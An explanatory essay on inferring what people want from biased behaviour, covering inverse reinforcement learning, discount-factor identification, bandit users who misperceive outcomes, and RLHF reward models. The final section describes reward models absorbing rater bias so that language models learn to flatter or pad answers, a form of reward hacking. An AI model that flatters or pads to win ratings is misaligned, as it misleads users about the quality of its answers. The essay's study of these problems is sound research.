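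Wei and colleagues say that the prior only partly separates high rewards from false optimism. They mainly wanted to produce good behaviour from limited data. A high $\lambda$ helps with that because it lets the system assume the worst wherever the data contain no examples, and so plan cautiously there. In tests on simulated robots, their algorithms outperformed earlier ones. Those tests measured how well the robots moved, not whether the system had correctly divided a biased person's behaviour into wishes and beliefs.

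### People who are still learning

A new subscriber to a film service tries comedies, dramas and documentaries before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* treats early choices like these as mistakes made while a person is still learning what they like, and compares two assumptions about how that person learns.

Under the weaker assumption, the person is a *no-regret learner*, whose average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do well by predicting that the best action is whatever the person did last time. If the person repeatedly makes the same kind of choice, the observer's total loss exceeds the person's own by at most 1. But the observer cannot learn much else. Someone who ends up watching only thrillers may find comedies nearly as good or unbearable, and an assistant would need to know which if the service ran out of thrillers. Whatever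 method the observer uses, there is some learner for whom the observer's estimate of the full reward function never improves.

A learner who chooses by the softmax formula reveals more, because the noise in their choices provides information that a more competent learner's choices would not. As the viewer's estimates settle, the frequencies of their choices approach those that the formula gives for their true rewards. If the viewer ends up with 67% thrillers, 24% comedies and 9% dramas, and $\beta = 1$, then thrillers are about one unit better than comedies, and comedies about one unit better than dramas.

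Both assumptions allow only mistakes that fade over time. Carol has bought cake at the counter for years, and Bob has smoked for decades, so this model would count both habits as things they want. The model can also mistake a real preference for an error. If a viewer used to love comedies but has grown tired of them, it treats the old taste as inexperience.

### When does impatience have only one possible value?

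Economists have closely studied when behaviour is enough to identify a bias parameter such as the discount factor, which they need to predict how people respond to taxes, prices and new products. Their main tool is the *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that some circumstance changes the future consequences of an action but not its immediate reward. A person who reacts strongly to such a change must care about the future. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) mentions studies that applied this reasoning to the resale price of textbooks and the quality of a console's future games.

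Consider a canteen on the last two days before it closes for the summer. In some years, anyone who buys a salad on the first day gets a voucher for a better lunch on the second. The voucher does not change how the salad tastes. A customer choosing between salad and cake on the first day takes the salad 50% of the time without the voucher and 62% of the time with it, so the voucher raises the log-odds of salad by 0.5.

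The second day shows how much the voucher is worth. The customer then skips lunch 37% of the time without a voucher and 14% of the time with one. If skipping lunch is worth 0, and $v(a)$ is the value of each option on that day, the softmax formula gives

$$P(\text{skip}) = \frac{1}{\sum_a e^{v(a)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log \sum_a e^{v(a)} = -\log P(\text{skip}).$$

The left side of the second equation is the expected value of having that day's choice, including the customer's passing moods. It is about 1 without the voucher and about 2 with it. One more unit tomorrow therefore moves today's choice by half a unit, so the customer's discount factor is 0.5. The customer's taste for today's salad cancels out because it is the same with and without the voucher.

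With more than two days, the answer may not be unique. Suppose a change gives the customer one more unit tomorrow and takes one unit away the day after. With a discount factor $b$, today's choice shifts by $b - b^2$, so a shift of 0.24 fits both $b = 0.4$ and $b = 0.6$. The shift is small both for a very impatient person, who hardly cares about the gain, and for a very patient one, for whom the loss nearly cancels it. Abbring and Daljord prove that an exclusion restriction generally narrows the discount factor to a short list of values, not to a single value as many applied studies had assumed. Data can also contradict the restriction. In this example the shift can never exceed 0.25, so an observed shift of 0.4 would refute the assumptions.

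A discount factor alone does not tell an assistant what to correct, because a steady preference for sooner rewards may be part of what the person wants. Economists therefore often use two numbers. A reward one day away gets the weight $\beta\delta$, a reward two days away $\beta\delta^2$, and so on. Here $\delta$ is ordinary discounting, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in the softmax formula) is an extra penalty on every delayed reward. Carol, who halves every delayed reward however long the wait, has $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$. An assistant would normally respect $\delta$ and correct for $\beta$, so mistaking part of one for the other is absorption or reverse absorption.

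In a 2015 study of women's decisions about mammograms, the economists Hanming Fang and Yang Wang claimed that enough exclusion restrictions would almost always determine both numbers, along with how well people foresee their own bias. Their proof relied on having more equations than unknowns. Abbring and Daljord (2019) showed in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* that the theorem was empty, because the exceptions it allowed included all the data that the model could produce. One of their examples has two unknowns and three observations, each of which equals the sum of the unknowns. No amount of such data reveals either unknown separately, and Bob's constant addiction poses the same difficulty.

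Abbring and colleagues then worked out how far exclusion restrictions narrow down $\beta$ and $\delta$ for people who foresee their own impatience. Observing the last two periods reveals only the product $\beta\delta$. With a third period, the person's first choice depends partly on how they weigh two future dates against each other, and $\delta$ enters that comparison without $\beta$. Two suitable restrictions then usually leave a finite number of possible pairs of $\beta$ and $\delta$, and just one in the three-period case.

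In practice, $\beta$ and $\delta$ are still hard to estimate separately. Suppose their true values are $\beta = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.9$. A reward then has a weight of 0.54 after one day and 0.486 after two. A study that measures each weight to within 0.05 gives a fairly good estimate of the product $\beta\delta$. But $\delta$, the ratio of the second weight to the first, could be anything from 0.74 to 1.09, and $\beta$ could be anything from 0.45 to 0.80. Abbring and colleagues had the same trouble in their simulations, and they recommend looking for reversals of preference instead.

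Carol's lunches contain such a reversal. When she orders ahead, the cake is one day away and the benefit of the salad two days away, and she chooses the salad. At the counter she chooses the cake. If $c$ and $s$ are the values of cake and salad, then

$$\beta\delta^2 s > \beta\delta\, c \quad\text{and}\quad c > \beta\delta\, s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta > \frac{c}{s} > \beta\delta.$$

It follows that $\beta$ is below 1, whatever cake and salad are worth to her. Two observations are enough to show that she is biased, but not how strongly. The argument still assumes that her tastes are the same on both occasions, and this assumption is also an exclusion restriction.

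### Actions with a known value

The voucher calculation also assumed that skipping lunch was worth 0. That makes skipping lunch an *anchor action*, an action whose reward is assumed, like replacing the engine in the bus study. The assumed reward affects how much bias the observer finds.

Perhaps the customer dislikes wasting things, so that skipping lunch with a voucher in hand is worth $-0.5$. The second day with a voucher is then worth 1.5 instead of 2, and the voucher adds only half a unit. Since the voucher also moved the first day's choice by half a unit, the discount factor is 1 and the customer is not impatient. An economist who sets the anchor at 0 gets a perfect fit but reports a discount factor of 0.5, mistaking a dislike of waste for a bias.

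The safest anchors are actions after which nothing more happens. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read fiction in paid instalments. Readers can always stop, and the study assumes that those who do get nothing more from the story. With the value of stopping set to 0, the value of reading on follows from how often people do it. But a reader who abandons a story halfway may still wonder how it ends, and the model would count that curiosity as part of the pleasure of reading.

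### What does a wrong limit cost?

Chan and colleagues found that when an observer knows a person's bias exactly, a biased person is often easier to understand than a rational one. In one of their examples, a far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether they like high speeds or low ones, so an observer learns nothing about the preference. A short-sighted driver reveals it, because they start to pass on the wrong side if they like speed and stay put if they don't.

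The canteen is a simpler case. Cake is worth 6 to a customer, and the observer thinks salad is equally likely to be worth 7, 10 or 14. An unbiased customer always takes the salad, so the observer never learns how much it is worth. A customer who halves delayed rewards takes the cake if salad is worth 7 or 10 and the salad if it is worth 14. An observer who knows about the bias can rule out at least one possibility after a single lunch.

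Chan and colleagues tested this in 20 small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions, and scored each inference by the probability it gave to the true one. For every bias they tried except loss aversion, a correctly modelled person with that bias at some strength revealed more about the reward function than a perfect planner did. Assuming the right type of bias at only roughly the right strength still worked better than assuming random errors.

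A wrong model of bias can be worse than none. Suppose the customer who halves delayed rewards values salad at 10, and the observer attributes the choice of cake to softmax noise with $\beta = 1$. The observer initially gives the true value a probability of 1/3. That probability falls to 6% after the customer takes cake once, and to about 1 in 3,300 after three times. Because the observer's model doesn't include impatience, it explains the choices by lowering its estimate of salad's value, and becomes almost certain that salad is worth only 7. When the canteen introduces a pie worth 8, an assistant with this belief serves the pie instead of salad, and the customer loses 2 units. In simulations, Chan and colleagues likewise found that treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational could give worse results than ignoring the person's behaviour.

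Chan and colleagues could not have checked this by asking real people for their goals. They would have had to interpret the answers with some model of human bias, and if that model was wrong, the check would have been wrong in the same way.

Real models will always be somewhat wrong, so much depends on whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) has a theorem for each possibility. The pessimistic theorem concerns actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a steering wheel. A finite set of recordings contains almost none of the possible angles, so one can construct a driver who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, except for a sharp preference for the precise angles recorded, which depends on the reward in a peculiar way. However small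 the difference between this driver and the model, the inferred reward can still be off by a large fraction of the greatest possible error.

No real driver has a quirk that happens to match the recordings, and the optimistic theorem excludes such cases. Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that describe the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

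where $\pi^*$ is the person's real behaviour, $\tilde\pi$ is the behaviour that the model predicts for the true reward, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A better model of people then guarantees a tighter bound on the error in the reward.

The constant $c$ measures how sharply the person's behaviour responds to the reward, and it can be small. The more consistent a person is, the more a slightly wrong model distorts the inferred difference in value. If a model predicts that someone will take an action 50% of the time and they take it 55% of the time, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is about 0.005 and the inferred difference is off by 0.2. If the model predicts 98% and the true rate is 96.5%, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is about the same, but the inferred difference is off by almost 0.6.

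The theorem also requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward grows, it never becomes more attractive as the reward grows further. A tennis player who chokes on important points breaks this rule. As the stakes rise, a bad serve first becomes less likely and then more likely, so the same serves fit both a player who hardly cares and one who cares too much. A small error in the bias model can switch the conclusion from one to the other. Hong and colleagues found that a simple navigation problem also breaks the rule. But in their experiments with several simulated biases and with real people playing Lunar Lander, small errors in the bias model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

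Hong and colleagues' bound also assumes that the data would determine a single reward function if the model of the person were right, and this condition matters most for absorption. They deliberately set the identification problem aside to study misspecification alone. The bound therefore gives no guarantee when a flexible planner and an unknown reward can be combined in different ways to explain the same behavior. It also doesn't cover Skalse and Abate's cases, in which the best policy remains undetermined even when the pattern of discounting is known.

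### Keeping every reward that fits

If limits on the bias model leave several reward functions possible, a system can report all of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, by Kim and colleagues, takes this approach furthest, because it uses no model of bias, only a limit on each demonstrator's losses. Adding demonstrators can shrink the set of rewards that satisfy these limits but never enlarge it. A new demonstrator is sure to shrink the set if they spend enough time on actions that no earlier demonstrator tried and their own loss limit is low enough.

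Kim and colleagues construct data for which the whole set gets arbitrarily close to the correct set, but two methods that return a single answer keep an error of fixed size. One is a standard method based on softmax choice, and the other is based on ranking the demonstrators.

A reward function that gives the same value to everything makes every policy equally good, so nobody loses anything under it and no demonstration can exclude it from the set. It resembles the indifferent pair. To get a usable answer, the engineer has to add a requirement that favours rewards which separate what people did from what they could have done. If someone sets a limit too low, the set will exclude the true reward, and no later data can restore it.

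An assistant can act on a set of candidates without deciding which one is true. If Carol's discount factor must be either 0.4 or 0.6, the two values that fitted the same shift in behaviour, then by the formula $s = 5/d$ salad is worth either 12.5 or 8.3 to her. Either way, it is better than a cake worth 6, so the assistant can serve it without knowing how impatient she is. Rawat and Rust cite similar results in economics, where some predictions about a new policy hold for every reward function that fits the data.

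The choice is harder with a pie worth 10, because the pie is better than the salad under one account and worse under the other. If the assistant serves the salad, Carol loses at most 1.7 units, and if it serves the pie, she loses at most 2.5, so the salad is the safer choice. The comparison works because the limit on her planner already excluded the account in which she dislikes food. If the set contained both a reward function and its negative, the worst-case loss would again be at least half of the largest possible loss.

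## Can questions or interventions separate what watching cannot?

Carol's assistant could not determine whether salad was worth 12.5 or 8.3 to her, and so whether a pie worth 10 would be better for her. Watching her at the counter cannot settle this. The pie's reward is immediate there, while the salad's delayed benefit counts for only 5 under either account, so she takes the pie. If the assistant asks her to order a day ahead, both rewards are delayed and her bias shrinks them by the same factor. She then picks the salad if it is worth 12.5 and the pie if the salad is worth 8.3.

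A question or an experiment adds data by putting the person in a situation where rival accounts make different predictions. Neither can separate accounts that agree in every situation, such as Carol's impatience and its negation. The no-free-lunch theorem already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so new evidence helps only when combined with some assumption about the planner. But that assumption may be easier to believe than the ones passive watching requires.

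### A user who misreads outcomes

Biechy and colleagues study a user who repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which succeeds with a fixed probability that the user does not know. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem. The options could be four restaurants, with a good meal as a success. The user chooses by Thompson sampling. For each restaurant, they draw a success rate at random from their current beliefs, then go to the restaurant with the highest draw. After the meal, they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

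An unbiased user sees each outcome accurately, while a biased user misperceives some outcomes and then reasons correctly from what they think they saw. The observer sees which restaurant the user picks but never sees how the meal turned out.

Under a *static* bias, the errors do not depend on what the user expects. The user perceives a good meal as good with probability $u$ and a bad meal as good with probability $v$. If a restaurant serves good meals at the rate $\mu$, the user perceives good meals at the rate

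$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

An unbiased user might live in another town, where the restaurants really do serve good meals at the rates $\nu$. If both users start with the same beliefs, their first choices have the same probabilities. At any given restaurant, they perceive a good meal with the same probability. After the same choice and the same perceived meal, they hold the same updated beliefs, so their next choices also have the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues use this argument to prove that the two users' choices have identical distributions over any length of time.

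With $u = 0.75$ and $v = 0.15$, for instance, true rates of 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% look to the user like 27%, 45%, 51% and 36%. Biechy and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier to tell biased from unbiased users, and computed the best possible statistical rule. All stayed at 50% accuracy, even with 800 choices per user, and a small language model, Qwen3-4B, did no better.

In that example the user still ranks the restaurants correctly. Another tested bias has $u = 0.3$ and $v = 0.8$, so a restaurant with 90% good meals seems to have 35%, and one with 20% seems to have 70%. This user settles on the worst restaurant, and an assistant that trusts the user's choices will book a table there.

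### Sixteen failures in a row

Confirmation bias works differently, because the distortion depends on what the user already believes. The more confident users are that a restaurant is good, the more likely they are to perceive a bad meal there as a good one. Early luck with a worse option can then keep them choosing it. In one simulation, the four options had success rates of 50%, 80%, 60% and 30%. Over 1,000 choices, the biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones, and 1,824 of the 4,000 got stuck on the 50% option. Nobody has shown whether choices alone can reveal this kind of bias.

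The observer can expose the bias by making the user's favourite option fail. An unbiased user notices the failures and stops choosing it, while a biased user perceives successes and continues. In the coercive version of the test, the user has to keep choosing the option while the observer spoils every outcome and then watches the user's next free choice. In the gentler version, the observer spoils the outcome only when the user picks the option voluntarily. The coercive test took 16 rounds to identify 95% of simulated users correctly, and the gentler one took 27. An unbiased user suffered about 16 spoiled outcomes in the coercive test and 10 in the gentler one.

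Those figures depend on a strong bias and on users who already trust the option. The simulated users began the test expecting the option to succeed five times in six. With a much weaker bias, the gentler test had still not reached the same accuracy after 600 rounds.

Forced failures can also reveal nothing. Suppose a user with a static bias recognises every bad meal but mistakes some good ones for bad ($v = 0$). A forced failure looks the same to this user as to the unbiased user in the other town, so no number of forced failures would break Biechy and colleagues' equivalence. Forced *successes* would break it, because the unbiased user would recognise all of them and the biased user only some. An observer therefore needs some idea of the bias before choosing an experiment to reveal it.

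### Circumstances are not goals

Biechy and colleagues' test distinguishes a user who stays with an option because they misread the outcomes from one who stays because the option really is good. Both users want the same thing, and the observer knows what it is but doesn't know the planner or the world. Absorption, by contrast, is a confusion between the planner and the reward.

The passive result extends easily to preferences. If we read the rates $\nu$ as tastes, a diner who misjudges meals behaves exactly like one who judges them accurately and enjoys different restaurants. The intervention is harder to extend, because the observer has to know what the person would count as a failure. Suppose somebody keeps eating at a restaurant through 16 bad dinners because a friend owns it. The test classifies this diner as having confirmation bias, so the bias model absorbs the diner's loyalty. To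 rule that out, the observer has to assume that the diner cares only about the food. Known-reward calibration requires the same kind of assumption, and forcing failures does not weaken it.

Biechy and colleagues would strictly prohibit fabricating outcomes. They write that even 16 consecutive failures would be far too disruptive in a real product, and that people might leave out of annoyance or distrust rather than because their beliefs had changed. A user who stays may also be right, just as someone who has eaten well at a restaurant for years has good reason to discount a strange run of bad meals, especially one that an observer has staged. The gentler test involves fewer failures, but it does not settle questions of consent or of harm to people it misclassifies. Biechy and colleagues would accept only low-stakes tests with consent and with counter-evidence that the user can check, and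 they add that finding a bias does not by itself make anyone better off.

### A robot that says what it is unsure about

A system can also ask openly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who guides a robot arm to show it how to carry coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. Perhaps the laptop does not matter to them, or perhaps the cup took all their attention. In the model, the probability of a path $\tau$ is

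$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ measures some feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they pay to it. The demonstrations reveal only the product. A product of 0.2 fits a person who cares a lot and hardly attends ($\theta = 2$, $\beta = 0.1$) as well as one who attends fully and hardly cares ($\theta = 0.2$, $\beta = 1$).

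The robot looks for features that vary more than they would if somebody were controlling them. It then tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on the laptop. When fitting the reward, it uses the same $\theta$ for both sets of demonstrations but separate attention weights for each. It sets attention to the laptop low before the request and high afterwards, and does the reverse for the other features.

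Suppose the product for the laptop rises from 0.2 to 2 after the request. If the person's wishes have not changed, their attention must have risen tenfold. The data determine that ratio but not the level of attention before or after the request, so the robot can conclude that $\theta = 2$ only by assuming that the person now attends fully. Ordinary IRL assumes equal attention to everything at all times. Merker and colleagues instead assume full attention after a request, which is no weaker an assumption but is easier to believe because the robot has just asked for that attention.

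In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave new demonstrations with no guidance, after watching the robot's own attempt, and after the robot had named the neglected feature. The robot's chosen paths were scored on a scale where the worst and best paths differ by 1. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot's attempt.

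Most of that gain came from the assumption about attention. When the researchers fitted the explained demonstrations without separate weights, the score fell by 0.017. When they used separate weights in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. The explanations still changed what people did. Participants mostly reported concentrating on the feature the robot had named, and they controlled the other features less tightly.

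Participants also understood the request in two opposite ways. Some came closer to the laptop than they otherwise did, to demonstrate a safe working distance, while others stayed as far away as they could. A robot that assumes full attention records both distances as preferences. The researchers had told everybody at the start that the laptop mattered, so the study could not show whether the robot would recognise someone who did not care about it. Such a person, asked to focus on the laptop, might well steer around it to be helpful, and the robot would mistake this for a preference, which is reverse absorption.

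### Choices that do not count

Economists face a version of this problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) notes that several well-known models of imperfect choice remain ambiguous even when the analyst knows what a person would choose from every possible menu. Some economists have therefore turned to evidence other than choices.

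Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, give that evidence a limited role. They start from choices alone, and count one option as better than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. When choices conflict, they accept the ambiguity: Carol picks salad in advance and cake at the counter, so neither ranks above the other.

Bernheim and Rangel then use outside evidence to mark some choices as suspect because the person misunderstood the options. Suppose somebody chooses one option after hearing both described, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If an eye doctor certifies that this person is blind, the first choice is the better guide to what they want. Similarly, American visitors to Britain step in front of cars because they look only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Their behavior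 doesn't show that they want to be run over. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that is made in a suspect situation and contradicted by the person's choices in other situations.

This assumption is strictly weaker than the traditional one, since it requires people to choose well in some situations rather than all. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) describes an application to sales tax, where economists assume that shoppers choose well when the displayed price includes the tax. If a shopper buys a mug labelled \$10 and pays \$1 of tax at the till, but doesn't buy the same mug when the label says \$11, economists treat only the second choice as evidence of what the shopper wants.

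The method helps less with Carol and Bob. Carol knows what cake and salad are, so we cannot exclude either of her choices as a misunderstanding. Some would trust her advance order because it is free of temptation, and others would trust her choice at the counter because people fully appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel describe both positions and hold that choices cannot show which is right. Letting Carol decide which of her choices should count does not help either. If she decides the day before, that is one more choice made at a distance, and asking her who should settle that question leads to a regress.

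For addiction, Bernheim and Rangel cite neuroscientific evidence that seeing a drug, or things associated with it, disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward. They would therefore rely only on choices made away from such cues. But Bob would turn down even a treatment that worked for everybody. If he refuses it with no cigarette in sight, they would have to either conclude that he wants to smoke or treat all his choices about smoking as suspect. When nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as in severe dementia, they suggest substituting the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound, but somebody would then have to decide who is similar to Bob.

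They also define welfare by the choices that remain and never try to infer a reward function, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to them directly. They make their normative assumption when they decide which choices remain.

### Can one look inside instead?

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player whose call fits both wanting to win money and wanting to lose to her opponent. They imagine reading the program she runs. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates the chance from her opponent's manner and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want to lose. A brain has no labeled variables, and even in a program this inference works only if the variable named "chance of winning" really stands for that chance.

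Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, explains that two models of a decision can fit the same choices but predict different brain signals, so brain measurements can tell them apart. A measurement might show, for example, that Bob reaches for a cigarette in response to a cue and expects little pleasure from smoking it. But Zhu argues that no measurement determines which of these quantities counts as welfare, so somebody still has to decide whether a craving is part of what Bob wants.

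### Does the theorem cover answers too?

Asking Carol which lunch she wants does not tell us which account of her is right. A question is a situation and an answer is an action, so the complete table of her behaviour already includes her answers. The theorem applies to this longer table as it did to the shorter one. In the negated account, when Carol tells the assistant to bring her salad, she is again choosing what she likes least.

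Her answer becomes evidence once we assume something about how she answers. Suppose she names the lunch that is better for her with probability $\rho$. An observer who starts out undecided and hears "salad" should then give odds of

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

to 1 that salad is better. With $\rho = 0.9$ the odds are 9 to 1, with $\rho = 0.6$ they are 1.5 to 1, and with $\rho = 0.5$ the answer is worthless. It is also worthless if the observer thinks that $\rho$ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and in that case a thousand answers are worth no more than one. So the observer does not have to assume that Carol is perfectly honest or knows herself perfectly, but does have to assume that she is right more often than wrong.

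This reverses known-reward calibration. The researcher fixes the part of the planner that answers questions and learns the reward. That part has to stay fixed during training. If the system can adjust $\rho$ to fit the data, it can again discount the graduate student's objection to submitting an early draft as a symptom of compulsion.

*Normative assumptions*, a series of blog posts about telling planners and rewards apart, takes the same approach to regret. Assuming that people's answers about their regrets are correct starts to narrow down the possible planner-reward pairs. A later post in the series considers training a system on a database of labelled lies, so that it learns which answers to distrust. But the labels are also people's answers, so this approach assumes that the labellers are correct instead of the speakers.

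A person's honest answers can still mislead if the bias affects them too. At the counter, Carol may sincerely say that she would rather have the cake. That afternoon, when the pleasure of the cake is over and the benefit of the salad would be arriving, she may sincerely regret it. A person who overvalues whatever is immediate can do so in both answers. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that they have blind spots about their own biases. Asking repeatedly averages out careless mistakes but not blind spots, which produce the same wrong answer every time.

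People also disagree about what counts as a bias. *Normative assumptions* compares three situations in which something irrelevant to a product changes what a buyer will pay for it. If the cause is a random number, nearly everybody calls the change a bias. If the seller has insulted the buyer, the case is less clear, and if the insult is going to be broadcast to the world, paying less seems reasonable. The behaviour is the same in all three, and we call it a bias or not depending on whether we think a person can sensibly care about the number, the insult or their reputation.

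Even so, assuming that people's answers are right more often than wrong is a much weaker assumption than that they act almost optimally in everything they do. Answers are also most useful when passive data can't distinguish between explanations. A thousand trips could not show whether the driver slows down near bicycles out of concern or by reflex, but the driver may well know. The remaining risk is that the driver slows down by reflex and has come to believe the reason is concern.

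## Does the same problem arise when language models are trained on human ratings?

Chatbot developers often train their models on people's comparisons between answers. A rater reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The developer then fits a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each answer a score $r$, so that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

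This is the softmax formula for two options with $\beta = 1$. To fit the model, the developer adjusts the network until it makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

The formula has no term for bias, so the reward model can absorb the raters' bias into its estimate of what they want, which is called reverse absorption. If raters systematically favour flattery, the reward model counts flattery as quality and the language model learns to flatter. Adding a separate term for bias is a possible remedy, but that term can also absorb what raters really want.

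### Moving value between reward and bias

Let $b$ be the pull that an answer exerts on raters beyond its real value to them. Then

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) + b(A) - b(B)\big).$$

For any function $h$ of the prompt and answer, the pair $r' = r + h$ and $b' = b - h$ has the same sum as $r$ and $b$, so it predicts the same choices between any two answers. The ratings determine only the sum $r + b$, up to a constant for each prompt, no matter how many the developer collects.

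The degenerate accounts of Carol's lunches correspond to choices of $h$. Setting $h = -r$ makes the reward zero, $h = b$ treats every bias as something the raters want, and $h = -2r$ reverses the sign of the reward.

Having several raters helps only with the ways they differ. *BA-DPO* (2026) splits each rater's bias into the average bias and that rater's deviation from it. It proves that the reward can absorb the average but not the deviations, because the reward depends on the answer and not on who is rating it. If one rater gives long answers an extra 0.2 and another gives them an extra 0.8, we can learn the difference of 0.6 from the data, but not whether the average of 0.5 is a bias. Even the difference could reflect the raters' tastes rather than bias.

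### Length and completeness

Suppose a short answer omits some useful steps. A long answer that includes them is worth 1 unit more to raters. Another answer is just as long but only repeats itself, so it is worth no more than the short one. Raters also have a bias of 0.5 units towards any long answer. They therefore prefer the complete answer to the short one 82% of the time, and the repetitive answer to the short one 62% of the time.

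If a developer leaves out the bias term, the padded answer gets a reward of 0.5 and the language model learns to pad. Another developer adds a term for length and lets it explain as much of the ratings as it can. If three quarters of the long answers in the data are complete and the rest are padded, long answers are rated $0.75 \times 1.5 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 1.25$ higher than short ones on average, and the length term accounts for the whole difference.

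| Answer | True value | Reward with no length term | Reward with the largest length term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, incomplete | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long, complete | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Long, padded | 0 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| Short, incomplete, well worded | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding the matching length term (0.5, 0 or 1.25) back to each of the three reward columns gives the same predicted ratings. But the 1.25 term has absorbed three quarters of the value of completeness, so a language model trained on the last column would write a well-worded answer that leaves out the useful steps.

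Researchers disagree about how much of the preference for length is a mistake. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that raters may unconsciously associate length with quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which fits a model of length bias, leaves open whether people's preferences are independent of length. Thorough explanations with evidence usually get higher ratings than vague ones, and users sometimes ask for long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that an older reward model rewards verbosity, while state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalise it.

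*One Bias After Another* also uses a test that could find the right split in our example. The researchers take correct answers to maths questions and have a language model pad them to an average of 477 words. Correctness stays the same, so they attribute any change in reward to length. In the example, comparing the short answer with a padded version would likewise give a bias of 0.5. The test assumes that extra words are worth nothing if the answer is equally correct. That is reasonable for a sum, but less so for an explanation to a beginner.

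### A judge that decides which ratings to trust

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, from May 2026, does not add a bias term. Instead, it lowers the assumed reliability $\beta$ of choices that look biased. A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias influenced a choice. The method then sets

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big),$$

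with $k = 30$ and $\theta = 0.4$ in the main experiment. A choice with $D = 0.3$ gets a $\beta$ of 0.95, and one with $D = 0.5$ gets 0.05. Suppose three raters pick a biased answer and one picks a sound answer. With $\beta = 1$ for everyone, the biased answer comes out 1.1 units ahead. If the judge gives the three biased choices $D = 0.5$ and the sound one $D = 0.3$, the sound answer comes out 2.6 units ahead.

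The researchers tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 biases, such as anchoring. To simulate the raters, they labelled the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. Before this training, the language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed $\beta$ of 1 reduced this to 1.8%, while training with a variable $\beta$ raised it to 67.6%.

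The judge determines the split between preference and bias. For the 21 biases the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the method gained more than 80 percentage points over a fixed $\beta$. For the four it recognised with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's verdicts where it was systematically wrong, so the method was calibrated on a small amount of data with known rewards.

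The experiment could detect one kind of lost quality. When the researchers added noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell to 57%, a right verdict still helped 1.12 times as much on average as a wrong one hurt. But the dataset defines one answer to each question as correct. Someone who continues a failing project to keep a promise to a partner may choose the same answer as someone who cannot let go of money already spent, and the test would count discounting either choice as a success. The paper acknowledges a risk of paternalism, but says it reinterprets choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational.

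Letting reliability vary also creates a new ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer an average reward and a spread, and proves that comparisons alone cannot determine the two. It therefore adds data on how likely an answer's value is to exceed each of two fixed thresholds. If the value follows a bell curve and has an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1, its average and standard deviation must both be 1. This separates reward from noise but not from a bias that raters share, because raters who overvalue long answers in comparisons will probably overvalue them against a threshold too.

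### Removing spurious features

Another approach removes misleading features from an answer before scoring it. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden factors generate each text and that some of them are spurious. If the developer can name a stand-in for the spurious factors, such as length, the method keeps the largest set of factors statistically independent of that stand-in. They prove that this set can be recovered from the data, up to a reversible transformation, if the spurious factors vary enough with the stand-in.

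This definition would make the wrong split in the length example. Complete answers tend to be long, so completeness is not independent of length and the method would have to discard it as spurious. The theorem guarantees that the method finds the factors independent of length, but not that those are the only factors people care about.

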